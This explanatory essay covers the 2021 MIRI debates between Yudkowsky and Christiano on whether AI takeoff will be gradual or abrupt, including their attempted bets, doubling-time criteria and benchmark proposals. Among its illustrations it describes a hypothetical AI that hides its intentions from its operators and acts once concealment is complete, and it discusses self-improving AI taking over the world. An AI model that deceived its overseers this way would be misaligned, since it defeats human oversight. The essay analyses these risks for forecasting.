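# The search for near-term predictions that separate gradual and discontinuous views of AI progress

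## The two views before 2021

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having modest effects on the world to having capabilities far beyond those of humans. People who expect such a period disagree about its shape. On the gradualist view, transformative AI comes after years of slightly weaker AI that already has large, growing and obvious effects. On the discontinuity view, AI can cross a threshold after which its effects grow abruptly, even though no earlier system had effects on a comparable scale. The two sides disagree mostly about the years just before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that humans can do.

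Observing the years before AGI should settle at least part of the disagreement. In late 2021, a group of researchers tried to find events, observable before AGI, that people holding the two views would forecast differently. They talked for many hours and produced one well-defined bet.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was the main speaker for the discontinuity view. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center was the main gradualist. The series page for the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* also lists Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and Richard Ngo, who had moved to OpenAI by the time the transcripts came out. Almost all of them thought AGI could be catastrophic. Christiano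 cared about the shape of takeoff because it changes which safety plans make sense. A plan for a world already in upheaval from AI differs from a plan for a world that looks like 2018 except that somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

"Gradualist" is a relative term here. Scott Alexander reported in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

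### The debate with Robin Hanson

The argument began before Christiano joined it. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, an AI that is good at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still, and each improvement makes the next easier. The fast form is called "foom". In Yudkowsky's scenario it might take weeks or even hours and leave a single system able to take over the world. Hanson expected something slower and more spread out. An economist at Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson, arguing that superintelligence, if it came at all, would come gradually and in a decentralised way, with no dramatic advantage for whoever got there first. MIRI published the debate as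 a book of more than 700 pages, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Yudkowsky worked out the mechanism at length in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a 2013 technical report included in his volume with Hanson. The report examines the return on cognitive investment, meaning how much ability a mind gains from working to make itself smarter, and whether that gain is enough to produce a larger improvement next time. Yudkowsky could not observe an AI doing this, so he reasoned from history. By his own later description, he would take a historical observation, such as the growth of hominid intelligence, and ask what lower bound it put on the curve relating investment to output. He would then ask how the component curves rearrange when humans, rather than natural selection, do the building. This kind of argument helps predict how steep growth can get once AI starts to drive it.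 It offers much less guidance on what AI products will earn or how they will score on tests a few years earlier, and this gap caused much of the difficulty in 2021.

By then each side thought that recent history favoured it. Yudkowsky held that events from 2015 to 2020, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, had departed from Hanson's expectations even more than he had predicted, and he counted this underestimate as his own error. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader's notes on the series, he thought he had made a correct argument about a different subject, since Hanson's expectations failed for far more prosaic reasons than he had foreseen. Ngo thought the mistake was instead to treat recursive self-improvement as an idea that applies cleanly to the real world. Christiano thought that any predictions drawn from Yudkowsky's views for 2015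 to 2020 would have been "much more wrong than right". They could reach such opposite verdicts on the same five years because nobody had written down in advance what each view implied for that period.

### Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds"

Christiano published his essay "Takeoff Speeds" on his blog in February 2018. He argued that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better one would. So the incredibly intelligent AI would arrive in a world that earlier AIs had already changed, and the large effects of AI would begin sooner than people who expect a sudden jump think.

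Much of the support for the gradual view comes from what investors would do. Christiano argued that if a company can raise some sum to train an AGI that could take over the world, then it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half that sum six months earlier, train an AGI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. On the same reasoning, AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. In his September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued more specifically that if some final prototype could "foom" in a day, then years earlier another system could have done it in a month, and that earlier system would have been the one to do it.

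Christiano made the claim testable by stating it in terms of world economic output. He predicted that there would be a complete four-year interval in which output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in *T* years requires annual growth of 2^(1/*T*) − 1, which is about 19% for four years and 100% for one year. Christiano put growth in 2021 at 3 to 4% a year, which doubles output in roughly 18 to 23 years. He also predicted that an eight-year doubling (9% a year) would come before the first two-year doubling (41% a year). Both predictions require growth to pass through intermediate rates and stay at them long enough for output to double.

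In this definition, "complete" means that the four-year interval must end before the one-year interval starts. Otherwise, even an economy that grew at 3% a year and then doubled in a single year would count as a gradual takeoff, because the four years ending with that year also contain a doubling.

Christiano called his scenario "slow takeoff", which misleads newcomers, because he meant a process of a few years in which progress keeps speeding up. In the 2021 discussion he mentioned AI research whose doubling times shrink from 12 months to 6 to 3. If that pattern continued, an unlimited number of doublings would fit within two years. Ngo, who weighed the dispute in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, remarked that Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view, and that it might be more useful to compare both men with the mainstream than with each other.

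### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay section by section on 14 September 2021, beginning with his objection to how it described his side. Christiano had written that on the fast view growth accelerates from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, growth instead stays at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone, after which nobody is left to measure it. He could accept the doubling criterion only on a technicality. If an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the first one-year doubling, he would happily argue that no four-year doubling would come before it. He also thought world output was a poor test of AI progress because regulation holds back so much of the economy.

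Yudkowsky objected mainly to Christiano's assumption that a slightly worse AI would have nearly the same impact. He replied that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. He pointed out that no company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas reached a tenth of Amazon's market value, and that no cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with most of the same ideas and handled a tenth of the transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% slower.

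He gave several reasons why the proportion might fail. A system can perform far off the previous trend even if most of the insights behind it are old. The surroundings can also contain thresholds. For example, an AI that wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95% of what its actions mean does nothing, because it expects to be caught, while an AI that can hide everything strikes. The two have nearly equal abilities, but an outside observer sees no effect from the weaker one.

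Yudkowsky's most mathematical example concerned self-improvement and came from nuclear physics. In a reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons each neutron yields. Yudkowsky compared factors of 0.999 and 1.001, which differ by a fifth of one percent. After 10,000 generations, the first has shrunk the neutron population to about one 22,000th of its original size, and the second has multiplied it by about 22,000. A smooth change in the factor can thus produce an abrupt change in the outcome. If returns on AI research resemble this, a system just short of self-sustaining improvement may look unremarkable, and "before" in Christiano's argument may mean a month before, or an hour.

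Christiano responded by asking when AI would overtake human researchers at improving AI. Humans already improve AI at some speed, so he argued that AI should overtake them when it is roughly as fast as they are, which to him meant a doubling time of about a year. He saw no reason why this should happen only once AI could double its capability in ten seconds. This is a good reply to the simple version of the reactor analogy, because humans drive AI progress steadily from the start and a self-sustaining process has to grow out of their work. But the reply assumes that AI can be used for ordinary research while it is still mediocre, which Yudkowsky did not accept. He expected weird prototypes that nobody had used to automate much of anything.

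Yudkowsky conceded that, whatever happens, people will be able to look back over the development history and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one. Finding a precursor therefore can't show which view is right. Evidence that could separate the two views has to compare how much the precursor could do, or earn, with how much its successor could.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's most frequent example was human evolution. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech", as he put it, but nothing near 10% of the human effect on the environment. Relatively few added genes separated the two lineages, yet humans gained an enormous range of abilities at once. Brains that evolution had selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans were general enough to build nuclear plants without evolving further. Yudkowsky inferred that the space of possible minds has places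 where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

Christiano had anticipated the example in 2018. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Natural selection does not favour traits because they will help an animal's distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge on to the next generation, even if the group gains a great deal. In his view, a process changes smoothly on the measure it is optimising but can change very fast on others, so it is unsurprising if a simple change to chimpanzees enormously improved their technological ability. He argued that AI developers, by contrast, will be optimising for usefulness the whole time. They will make the simple, valuable changes early, while the systems are still weak, so usefulness should rise steadily.

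Yudkowsky thought this was an argument from ignorance. He said it shows that the circumstances differ, then assumes smoothness as the default without deriving it. For the gradualist view to be correct, he argued, developers must find a kind of AI general enough to double the world economy in four years but not general enough to build something better in the meantime, and the comparison with evolution does not show that such a kind exists. Christiano thought the difference in what was being optimised was a much simpler explanation of the human case than the idea that intelligence is unlike every other technology.

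Ngo's essay is the most careful attempt to find out what this exchange depends on. He put the chance at 50% that fairly simple changes, of the sort that perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection could produce, would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If they would, evolution left an easy improvement unmade, as Christiano's argument requires. The alternative is that culture is of little use until other abilities are in place. Ngo cited experiments by Lewis and Laland on how well a skill survives copying. When each learner has a 90% chance of copying it correctly, the skill passes through an average chain of about ten learners; at 95%, the chain is about twenty. A small gain in general ability can thus double the value of culture, and this jump would come from the nature of the problem, regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

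He also gave a 30% probability that humans will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AIs. The field of AI dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's critical book *Perceptrons*. One reader objected that developers' competence doesn't matter, because even developers as blind as evolution would get continuous progress as long as they kept judging their systems by how useful they were. But Ngo's essay had already raised the possibility that developers may be unable to specify usefulness as a training objective. They might instead train on whatever tasks are easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over. Usefulness would then again be a by-product of optimising something else, as technology was for chimpanzees.

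Ngo ended only slightly more inclined towards a very fast takeoff, which seems about right given the evidence. The human case shows that a small change in design can bring a vast change in ability. But it is a single case, produced by evolution, which optimises in unusual ways, and it doesn't show how likely AI developers are to meet such a change before their weaker systems have transformed the economy. The wider history of technology gives gradualists some support. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the years of earlier progress needed to match it. It reports that large jumps are rare across technologies and, given that rarity, finds no good argument for expecting one in AI. Yudkowsky disputed whether AI belongs among those technologies.

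### How an outcome counts as evidence

Arguments like these leave room for predictions to provide evidence, and the likelihood ratio is a standard measure of how much. It is the probability of what happened under one view divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds between the views by this ratio gives the new odds. The number of bits of evidence is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 2 is one bit and a ratio of 4 is two bits. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability he or she gave to what happened, so it is always zero or below, and closer to zero is better. The difference between two forecasters' log scores, in base 2, is the evidence in bits.

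Suppose gradualists give some event an 80% chance and their opponents give it 40%:

- It happens: the ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, one bit for the gradualists (log scores −0.32 and −1.32).
- It does not happen: the ratio is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, about 1.6 bits for their opponents (log scores −2.32 and −0.74).

If both sides had said 80%, the ratio would have been 1 and the result would not have favoured either view, however dramatic the event. Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff means odds of two to one against it, so even one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour would bring him to even odds. Bits from several predictions add up if each forecast takes account of the outcomes already known.

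### The conversations of 2021 and 2022

The exchanges took place on Discord, a chat platform, in channels that MIRI had set up for them. The preface to Ngo and Yudkowsky's opening transcript describes the series as a complete, lightly edited record of several channels. Rob Bensinger edited and posted the transcripts, and his *2021 MIRI Conversations* gives the posts in order.

- Early September 2021: Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss how hard it is to align AI with human intentions, with Nate Soares of MIRI as moderator.
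- 14 September 2021: Yudkowsky comments on "Takeoff Speeds" during the afternoon and evening. Christiano joins at 22:15, and the two talk until after midnight.
- 15 September 2021: Yudkowsky adds a further comment on whether the path to AGI will be common knowledge among investors.
- November and December 2021: MIRI publishes the first transcripts, including the exchanges of Christiano, Cotra and Shulman with Yudkowsky on AI progress and a group conversation on technology forecasting.
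- 28 February 2022: MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022), sent the next day, gives this as the date of the final posts, among them Christiano and Yudkowsky on AI predictions and human intelligence.

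## The first attempts to find a disagreement, September 2021

Christiano joined the channel on the night of 14 September and offered to bet. He expected most of the bets Yudkowsky might make about 2025 to turn out wrong, and he wanted them on record so that nobody could dispute this in hindsight. Yudkowsky was willing in principle, but his more confident claims were about AI that had already begun to far surpass humans, and he did not think he knew much about the years before that.

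Yudkowsky and Christiano spent the first night looking for a disagreement about world output, the speed of AI research, or income. They resumed with Cotra on 20 and 21 September, Shulman joined on the evening of the 21st, and the attempts continued until 24 September. A useful bet needed an event to which the two sides gave clearly different probabilities. It also had to settle before the end of the world, with either side able to win, and most proposals failed this second requirement.

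### World output

Christiano proposed betting that gross world product, the combined output of all countries, would grow by 10% in some year "before doom". He thought such growth very likely. His forecast of a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and he would expect growth to reach 10% before that.

Yudkowsky thought 10% would be hard to reach. World output is the sum of many small things, and most goods pass through several stages of production, so a huge improvement at one stage leaves the other stages limiting the total. Regulation limits it further. Designing a new vaccine took about a day, he said, while getting permission to sell it took years, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add almost nothing. Similarly, he said self-driving cars that handle 99% of road situations could be very valuable in a new city with fenced roads, but nobody was building such cities.

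Christiano expected early growth to come from factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and power lines, and he doubted that every country would refuse to build them. He didn't expect it to come from housing or medicine. Cotra added that Google already used machine learning to distribute work among its own AI chips, and that such back-end improvements would probably remain legal.

*Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* argues the point sector by sector. Shulman looked for parts of the American economy where the law already permits automation. Manufacturing is worth trillions of dollars, and new factories can be built wherever the rules are favorable. Warehousing and driving are each worth hundreds of billions. Restaurants, groceries and hotels together are worth around a trillion, finance more than that, and software nearly half a trillion, with almost no regulation of how companies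 write it. Even in law and medicine, a licensed professional can pass on a machine's advice and serve more clients. Shulman thought that large numbers of very capable chatbots could more than double output, even if the sectors that weren't automated became a growing share of costs.

Yudkowsky replied that he did not know how to use this kind of reasoning without getting wrong answers. He said that in early 2020 it would have led him to expect some country to build mRNA vaccine factories well ahead of approval and sell the doses to whoever would pay. Shulman answered that pharmaceuticals are in the most regulated tenth of the economy. He also said that past growth figures already include a normal rate of "insanity and screwups", so a forecast that extends them includes it too.

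Shulman is more convincing on regulation, since the vaccine example comes from one of the least favourable sectors. But even if companies are allowed to automate a trillion-dollar industry, they may not have time to. Shulman himself expected broadly human-level AI to lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year, and he relied on weaker systems producing a lot of value before then. Whether output rises first depends on how long those weaker systems are around, which the two sides already disagreed about.

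The 10% bet had simpler problems too. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound in which output grew by 10% after a pandemic year with no growth. They also had to check the normal growth rate, which Yudkowsky remembered as 5% and Christiano put at 3 to 4%, with a recent high of 5.5% in 2006–2007. The more serious problem, which Christiano pointed out immediately, was that Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended. And because Christiano had named no year, each year of ordinary growth would count only slightly against him. Yudkowsky would say only that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true than his own.

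A large rise in world output caused by AI would therefore be good evidence for the gradualists, but flat output fits both a coming discontinuity and a gradual takeoff that has not yet started. Total output also obscures changes in the production of computing capacity, the part of the economy that matters most here. Yudkowsky said he would take more notice if world output rose by only 10% because this production, at 2.5% of the total, had quadrupled, which would by itself add 7.5%. AI would then be speeding up the production of the computing capacity it runs on, which he considered a much more important part of a self-improvement cycle than general economic growth.

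### AI that doubles the speed of AI research

Christiano's next proposal concerned AI research itself. He predicted that at some point an AI system would make humans and AI together twice as good at making further AI progress, and that each later doubling would take less time. He wanted to establish that such a system would arrive, and then discuss what the world would look like just before and just after it did.

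Yudkowsky asked what would fulfil the prediction. In his example, an old, narrow algorithm helps lay out one of Google's AI chips, and researchers using the chip write in one month a paper that would have taken two. Christiano said this would count if narrow AI made every part of the research faster, so that the whole field moved at twice the speed. Yudkowsky asked whether that included the journal editors who approve the papers. Christiano then settled on measuring the field's overall output, given whatever bottlenecks exist in practice. He accepted that he would be wrong if some human gatekeeper always held that output back, because the doubling would never come.

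He also conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. His gradual forecast therefore depends on developers using AI for research as soon as it becomes useful.

Yudkowsky's remaining objection was that nobody can measure AI progress as a whole. He asked what the vertical axis would be on a graph of that progress. He had a rough feeling that progress was faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but could not say what had been faster. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a fixed task requires as methods improve, or holding spending fixed and tracking the quality of the results. Yudkowsky thought the first would be interesting to know but not obviously relevant to anything important.

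Christiano's final definition answers the complaint about journal editors but doesn't solve the measurement problem. A twofold speed-up compares the field's actual output with what the same people would have produced without AI, which nobody observes. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the definition and still disagree about whether the doubling had happened. Cotra later asked a narrower question, whether coding models would double or quadruple programmers' productivity before the end. Researchers could at least test this by having some programmers work without the model, but the conversation moved on before either man gave a forecast.

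Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree substantively about AI automating AI research. Christiano expected it to happen gradually, while the world was still recognisable. To Yudkowsky, AI doing all of the research sounded like something that would never happen, because the world would end first.

### How long an AI would need to take off alone

On 21 September Christiano tried to put the whole dispute into one graph, showing how long an AI system would take to reach a runaway takeoff if it worked without human help. He expected this time to fall smoothly over the years, and thought a natural guess was that it would halve each year, given the rate of progress in hardware and software at the time. His best guess was that Yudkowsky instead expected a critical range in which AI goes quickly from needing an extremely long time to needing very little, with no smooth graph.

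Cotra restated this more precisely. The number is infinite for the weakest systems, which would never take off however long they ran, and becomes finite at some level of ability. She suggested that Yudkowsky expected it to drop from infinity to a fairly small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a fairly large one and then keep falling. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement.

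Everyone accepted that an AI able to take off in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, but they disagreed about whether it would come more than two years before. Two years is about 8,800 times as long as two hours, or roughly 13 halvings, so if takeoff time halved every year, the second system would arrive about 13 years after the first. The two-year system would have finished its own takeoff long before then, which is why Christiano thought takeoff could not begin with a two-hour system. For Yudkowsky's scenario to happen, takeoff time would have to skip most of the values between infinity and a few hours.

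The graph makes the disagreement clear, but nobody can check it against data. Christiano said that building a system able to take off very slowly would be a big engineering project, and that nobody would attempt it because the result would be uselessly slow. So the early part of his curve consists of systems that don't exist. Cotra preferred to ask how much it would cost to build a system that takes off in a given time, and guessed that it would be quadrillions of dollars in 2021. Yudkowsky did not think a quadrillion dollars would be enough to scale up GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to that point. He did not think running it about a billion (2^30) times as long would be enough either.

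Christiano and Yudkowsky did not quite disagree even about GPT-3. Christiano accepted that it would never take off, since it would just keep producing web pages, but he thought this showed that it lacked any aim to improve itself, which was a separate question from its ability. They differed about later models. Christiano expected that GPT-5 would take off if somebody asked it to, though it would need a long time. Yudkowsky called this an underlying difference between them, but nobody proposed a way to test it. The next day, Rohin Shah concluded that no bet on the dispute could settle early, because the two agreed on basically everything up to the jump that Yudkowsky expected.

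### Software progress against hardware

Another difference emerged when Yudkowsky, explaining why world output seemed unimportant to him, remarked that having twice as much hardware might bring AGI forward by about three months. Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky really meant that three months of software progress were worth a doubling of computing power. Christiano's own estimate was about a year.

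The gap between the two estimates is large because the gains compound. If three months of better methods are worth one doubling, a year of them gives a 16-fold gain, compared with a twofold gain on Christiano's estimate. Over three years, the gains would be 4,096-fold and 8-fold.

OpenAI had already measured how much computing power it takes to train a system to a fixed standard at recognising images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Shulman said this amount halved every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Christiano predicted that similar graphs for other tasks would also mostly fall by less than half each year. He expected the same of the computing power needed to build an AI that could take off.

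Yudkowsky had been talking about the approach to AGI, not claiming that ordinary software was improving 16-fold a year. He expected software to matter increasingly more than hardware as AGI came nearer, and was most confident about the final phase. But he added that in this case he expected the effect to be visible earlier. This was a rare admission, and it gave people something they could measure on existing tasks every year, with results that could support either side.

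The proposal did not lead to a bet because the conversation moved to the evolution of intelligence. Cotra asked how far his view of software depended on what separates humans from chimpanzees, and they spent most of the next hour discussing why elephants and dinosaurs had not become intelligent. They never went back to agree on a set of tasks, a date and a rate, though this proposal probably needed less work to finish than any other from September.

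### Whether scaling stalls without a new design

By 2021, much of the progress in language models had come from training larger versions of the same design, the transformer, on more text. Yudkowsky called this approach "Stack More Layers" and expected its gains to run out. He thought GPT-3 lacked some deep core of general intelligence, and that a later model would need a major architectural innovation to acquire it. Christiano saw no missing core, and expected more layers, small fixes and perhaps a change in the training objective to be enough.

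If the approach did stall, that would support Yudkowsky's view, provided he and Christiano could agree on what a major innovation is. Christiano noted that OpenAI had already changed how the network normalises its internal values between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky would not count that change as a major innovation, though he did count the transformer. He declined to describe the innovations he had in mind because he did not want anyone to make them, but he offered to classify any that Christiano named.

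Christiano and colleagues then tried it with five examples:

- Letting the model look up stored text over a much longer context: borderline. Yudkowsky thought three times the context unimportant and 100 times important.
- Layers that solve an optimisation problem internally: large.
- Reusing the network's activations from one stretch of text in the next, with the same weights in every layer: not large compared with Transformer-XL, an existing model that already reused them.
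- Random internal actions trained by reinforcement learning: probably large.
- Mixture of experts, in which only part of the network runs for each input: he was inclined to say small, though it departs a good deal from simply adding layers.

Christiano observed that on this scale the field was already making more than one large change a year. Yudkowsky answered that finding a large change to try is easy, but finding one that works is much harder. Since the size of a design change could not settle the question, Christiano proposed looking at its effect. Either new designs keep performance on the old trend line, perhaps reducing the computing power needed by a factor of 10 or 100, or they scale far better than the trend. He thought this was the most fundamental version of the question. Yudkowsky was tired by then, and he also thought it was hard to bet on, because some odd trick might work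 much better than he expected and give a later model the missing ability without looking like a deep change.

The idea returned in a more precise form in the transcript of 22 to 24 September, which includes Ngo, Yudkowsky, Christiano, Cotra and Shulman. Christiano said that within a few years he would be very surprised if a single clever innovation improved results more than quadrupling spending on computing power. Yudkowsky immediately said he expected more gains of that size. They compared the fourfold figure with the transformer's first translation results. The transformer's improvement over the older recurrent networks was equivalent to using about 100 times the computing power for English to German, and about 10 times for English to French. Christiano did not expect gains like those to continue.

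They had finally found a number they disagreed on, and evidence about it could favour either side before AGI. They still had to define a single innovation. Christiano meant an advance that takes little work compared with all the earlier work on the same problem. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if 100 start-ups had raised $10 billion between them and one of them, with $100 million, found a method ten times as efficient. Christiano said it would. Yudkowsky also worried about a method that is only slightly better when first demonstrated but four or ten times better after other people have spent two years fixing it. Christiano worried about the choice of measure, because a big improvement on a measure that nobody had worked hard to improve would not surprise him. They did not turn the factor of four into a bet.

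### Income, spending and valuations

Money seemed a promising thing to predict because companies already track it. On the first night, Christiano and Yudkowsky considered Codex, OpenAI's new model for writing computer code. Christiano guessed that its value would climb quickly to some starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. He tentatively offered to bet against the path Christiano described.

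Christiano would not take those terms. Technologies often fail to earn money, and he would be no more surprised by failure than Yudkowsky would. Only sudden jumps in value would surprise him, so he wanted to bet on whether income would end up over or under some figure. Yudkowsky suggested a bet between a smooth exponential and a "jumpier" line, and asked how they would measure that. Each man then gave a reason why a bet on income might be unfair to Yudkowsky. Christiano said that slow adoption by programmers could smooth out a jump in ability. Yudkowsky said that competition could push a company's earnings far below the value its product creates.

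Christiano expected far larger sums in the later stages. He estimated that research spending in 2021 was about $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware, and expected it to reach trillions, with revenues probably in the trillions as well. Google was then about 1% of the American economy, and he thought it and its peers might together make up 10 to 20%. In his view, a surprise was unlikely in such an industry, because anyone trying to pull ahead would have to compete with trillions of dollars of accumulated research. Yudkowsky first responded that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his view, and he asked for something they could check earlier.

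A week later, Yudkowsky said that if spending on a single AGI project passed $50 billion, an observer should begin to lean weakly towards Christiano's view. At $10 trillion, he thought the evidence might favour Christiano by a factor of 20, or about 4.3 bits, though he did not rule out spending on that scale. After seeing Yudkowsky's number, Christiano also gave an estimate of about $10 trillion, but for the whole effort, including chip manufacture and data centres. He added that a fast takeoff would be much more likely if that total were smaller.

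Yudkowsky complained that signs like these let only Christiano win. Christiano was not predicting the spending for any particular year, so its absence by some date would not refute him. Christiano did name some financial events that would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. One was total research spending jumping from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Another was AI that could fully replace human programmers while investment in improving it stayed small. A third was a demonstration from DeepMind worth perhaps ten times what the company spent on research. Slow growth of AI overall would also count, even though Yudkowsky did not predict it. These tests are broadly fair, but they have no dates, and someone would have to estimate the value of the demonstration.

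Stock market valuations did not produce a disagreement either. Christiano thought that by the time AI took over its own improvement, making and researching hardware and software might account for 10 to 20% of GDP, and that a clear-sighted outsider would value the companies involved at 80% or more of GDP. He asked whether Yudkowsky's view committed him to predicting that AI companies would never be worth tens of trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky replied that he believed Nate Soares, who broadly shared his outlook, had bought AI stocks too.

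### The Riemann hypothesis before rapid growth

On 22 September Yudkowsky suggested working backwards from the end, and asked Christiano to name events that would make him worry that Yudkowsky's view was right, even if Christiano's own view did not rule them out. His example was a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, before growth in world output had clearly sped up. Such a proof would be a striking intellectual feat but would earn almost nothing, so it did not fit an account in which profit drives progress towards AGI.

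Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove it before world output grew by 7% a year for a sustained period, and guessed that Yudkowsky might say over 90%. Yudkowsky instead put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at perhaps 65% if AGI was fairly far off, and 40% if AGI came within about five years, because people in a hurry might not get round to it. He was confident mainly that the growth would not happen.

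On these numbers, the bet would have provided little evidence for either view. If Yudkowsky gave almost no chance to 7% growth before the end, his 65% and 40% are close to his probabilities for the proof coming first. A proof that came first would then favour his view by a likelihood ratio of about 2, or one bit, in the first case and only 1.2, or a quarter of a bit, in the second. Two days later Christiano added that he did not find an early proof very surprising, since he expected 7% growth late enough to leave plenty of time for mathematics. Before giving a probability of 80 or 90% to anything, Yudkowsky also wanted someone to estimate when growth might reach 7% without much help from AI.

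### Other proposals

Yudkowsky also proposed dropping formal bets for a while. He and Christiano would each say off the cuff where AI would be in three years, and someone would review the predictions afterwards. If one agreed with the other's prediction, its success would count for neither. Christiano thought this would have much of the value of betting. The table gives several more of the September proposals, some from this less formal kind of discussion.

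| Proposal | What each side expected | When anyone could check it | Why no bet followed | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's price markup on AI chips, which Christiano put at tenfold | Christiano: it shrinks, and Nvidia falls behind other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky: no forecast | Within a few years | It set Christiano against the market, with nobody on the other side | Yudkowsky and Christiano |
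| Factories that build factories | Christiano: they come before the end, but not before a four-year doubling of output. Yudkowsky: only after the end | Late | An early one would prove Yudkowsky wrong, but he had no way to win | Christiano and colleagues |
| AI passes a strict Turing test, with skilled judges trying to detect it | Christiano: not before a four-year doubling. Yudkowsky: not before the end | Late | Both expected it only near the end | Christiano and colleagues |
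| Ordinary good programmers earn $20 million a year | Yudkowsky: this would favour Christiano | No date | Only Christiano could win | Shulman and Yudkowsky |
| A model with ten trillion parameters | Cotra: one of a familiar design would perform as past trends predict. Yudkowsky: the size alone would not surprise him | When somebody trained one | Yudkowsky thought developers might chase the headline number | Shulman and Yudkowsky |
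| GPT-4 stays on trend in tests but seems little smarter in conversation | Yudkowsky: not very surprising. Shulman: the two measures stay together | On GPT-4's release | Yudkowsky thought a break by GPT-6 likelier than one by GPT-4 | Shulman and Yudkowsky |
| A single discovery sharply cuts error in programming or on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | Shulman: this would favour Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky: likelier on his own view | Any year | Yudkowsky would not predict it for the next three years | Shulman and Yudkowsky |

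### Benchmarks and the time from novice to expert

Cotra kept returning to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. Yudkowsky believed that trends sometimes break upward when somebody finds a faster way to make progress, but he could not say which trend would break next. Cotra therefore suggested using past results to predict how scores on a number of benchmarks would rise with model size, then betting on how many of those scores would exceed the predictions within two or three years.

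A basket of trends helps because small differences in probability add up. Suppose, for illustration, that Christiano gave each of 20 independent trends a 5% chance of breaking upward and Yudkowsky gave each 15%. A break in any one trend would favour Yudkowsky by 3 to 1. The chance of three or more breaks would be about 8% on Christiano's figures and 60% on Yudkowsky's, so that result would favour Yudkowsky by nearly 8 to 1, or about three bits of evidence.

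Christiano said they would have a bet if Yudkowsky could offer any way of counting upward breaks. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted they would settle on a definition of "break" and a pair of probabilities. He also thought that a trend good enough to measure would probably continue for at least one more step, partly because developers aim at the benchmarks they publish. Cotra offered to have somebody else assemble the list, but the offer did not lead to a contract.

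Yudkowsky offered one general forecast. He expected the time between an AI's becoming competent at a narrow task and its surpassing the best humans to keep getting shorter, as he thought it had from chess to Go. Christiano liked this and suggested measuring it in programming by the time AI takes to move from the work of a $50,000-a-year engineer to that of a $500,000-a-year one. He expected such transitions to take years, whereas chess and Go had taken decades. The problem, Yudkowsky thought, was that someone would collect historical figures showing the times shrinking, and Christiano would simply extend that trend too.

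To get past this, Christiano suggested that they make numerical predictions about particular skills. For example, he could estimate how long AI would take to go from the level of a median high-school student to that of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist, and Yudkowsky could bet against him. Yudkowsky did not accept the offer that day.

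## The dispute over past jumps in capability

After failing to find a future test, the two sides argued about past ones. Yudkowsky thought that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo should have surprised anyone who reasoned as Christiano did. Christiano said it hadn't particularly surprised him. He asked Yudkowsky either to stop counting AlphaGo as a success for his own view or to offer bets on similar future events. On 20 and 21 September they tried to work out how big a jump AlphaGo had been.

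### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

The usual measure of a Go program's strength is its Elo rating, which is also used in chess. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. A lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of games. A lead of 3,200 points means losing about one game in 100 million, and nobody could play enough games to check that. Ratings that far apart come from adding up many smaller gaps between programs that do sometimes beat each other.

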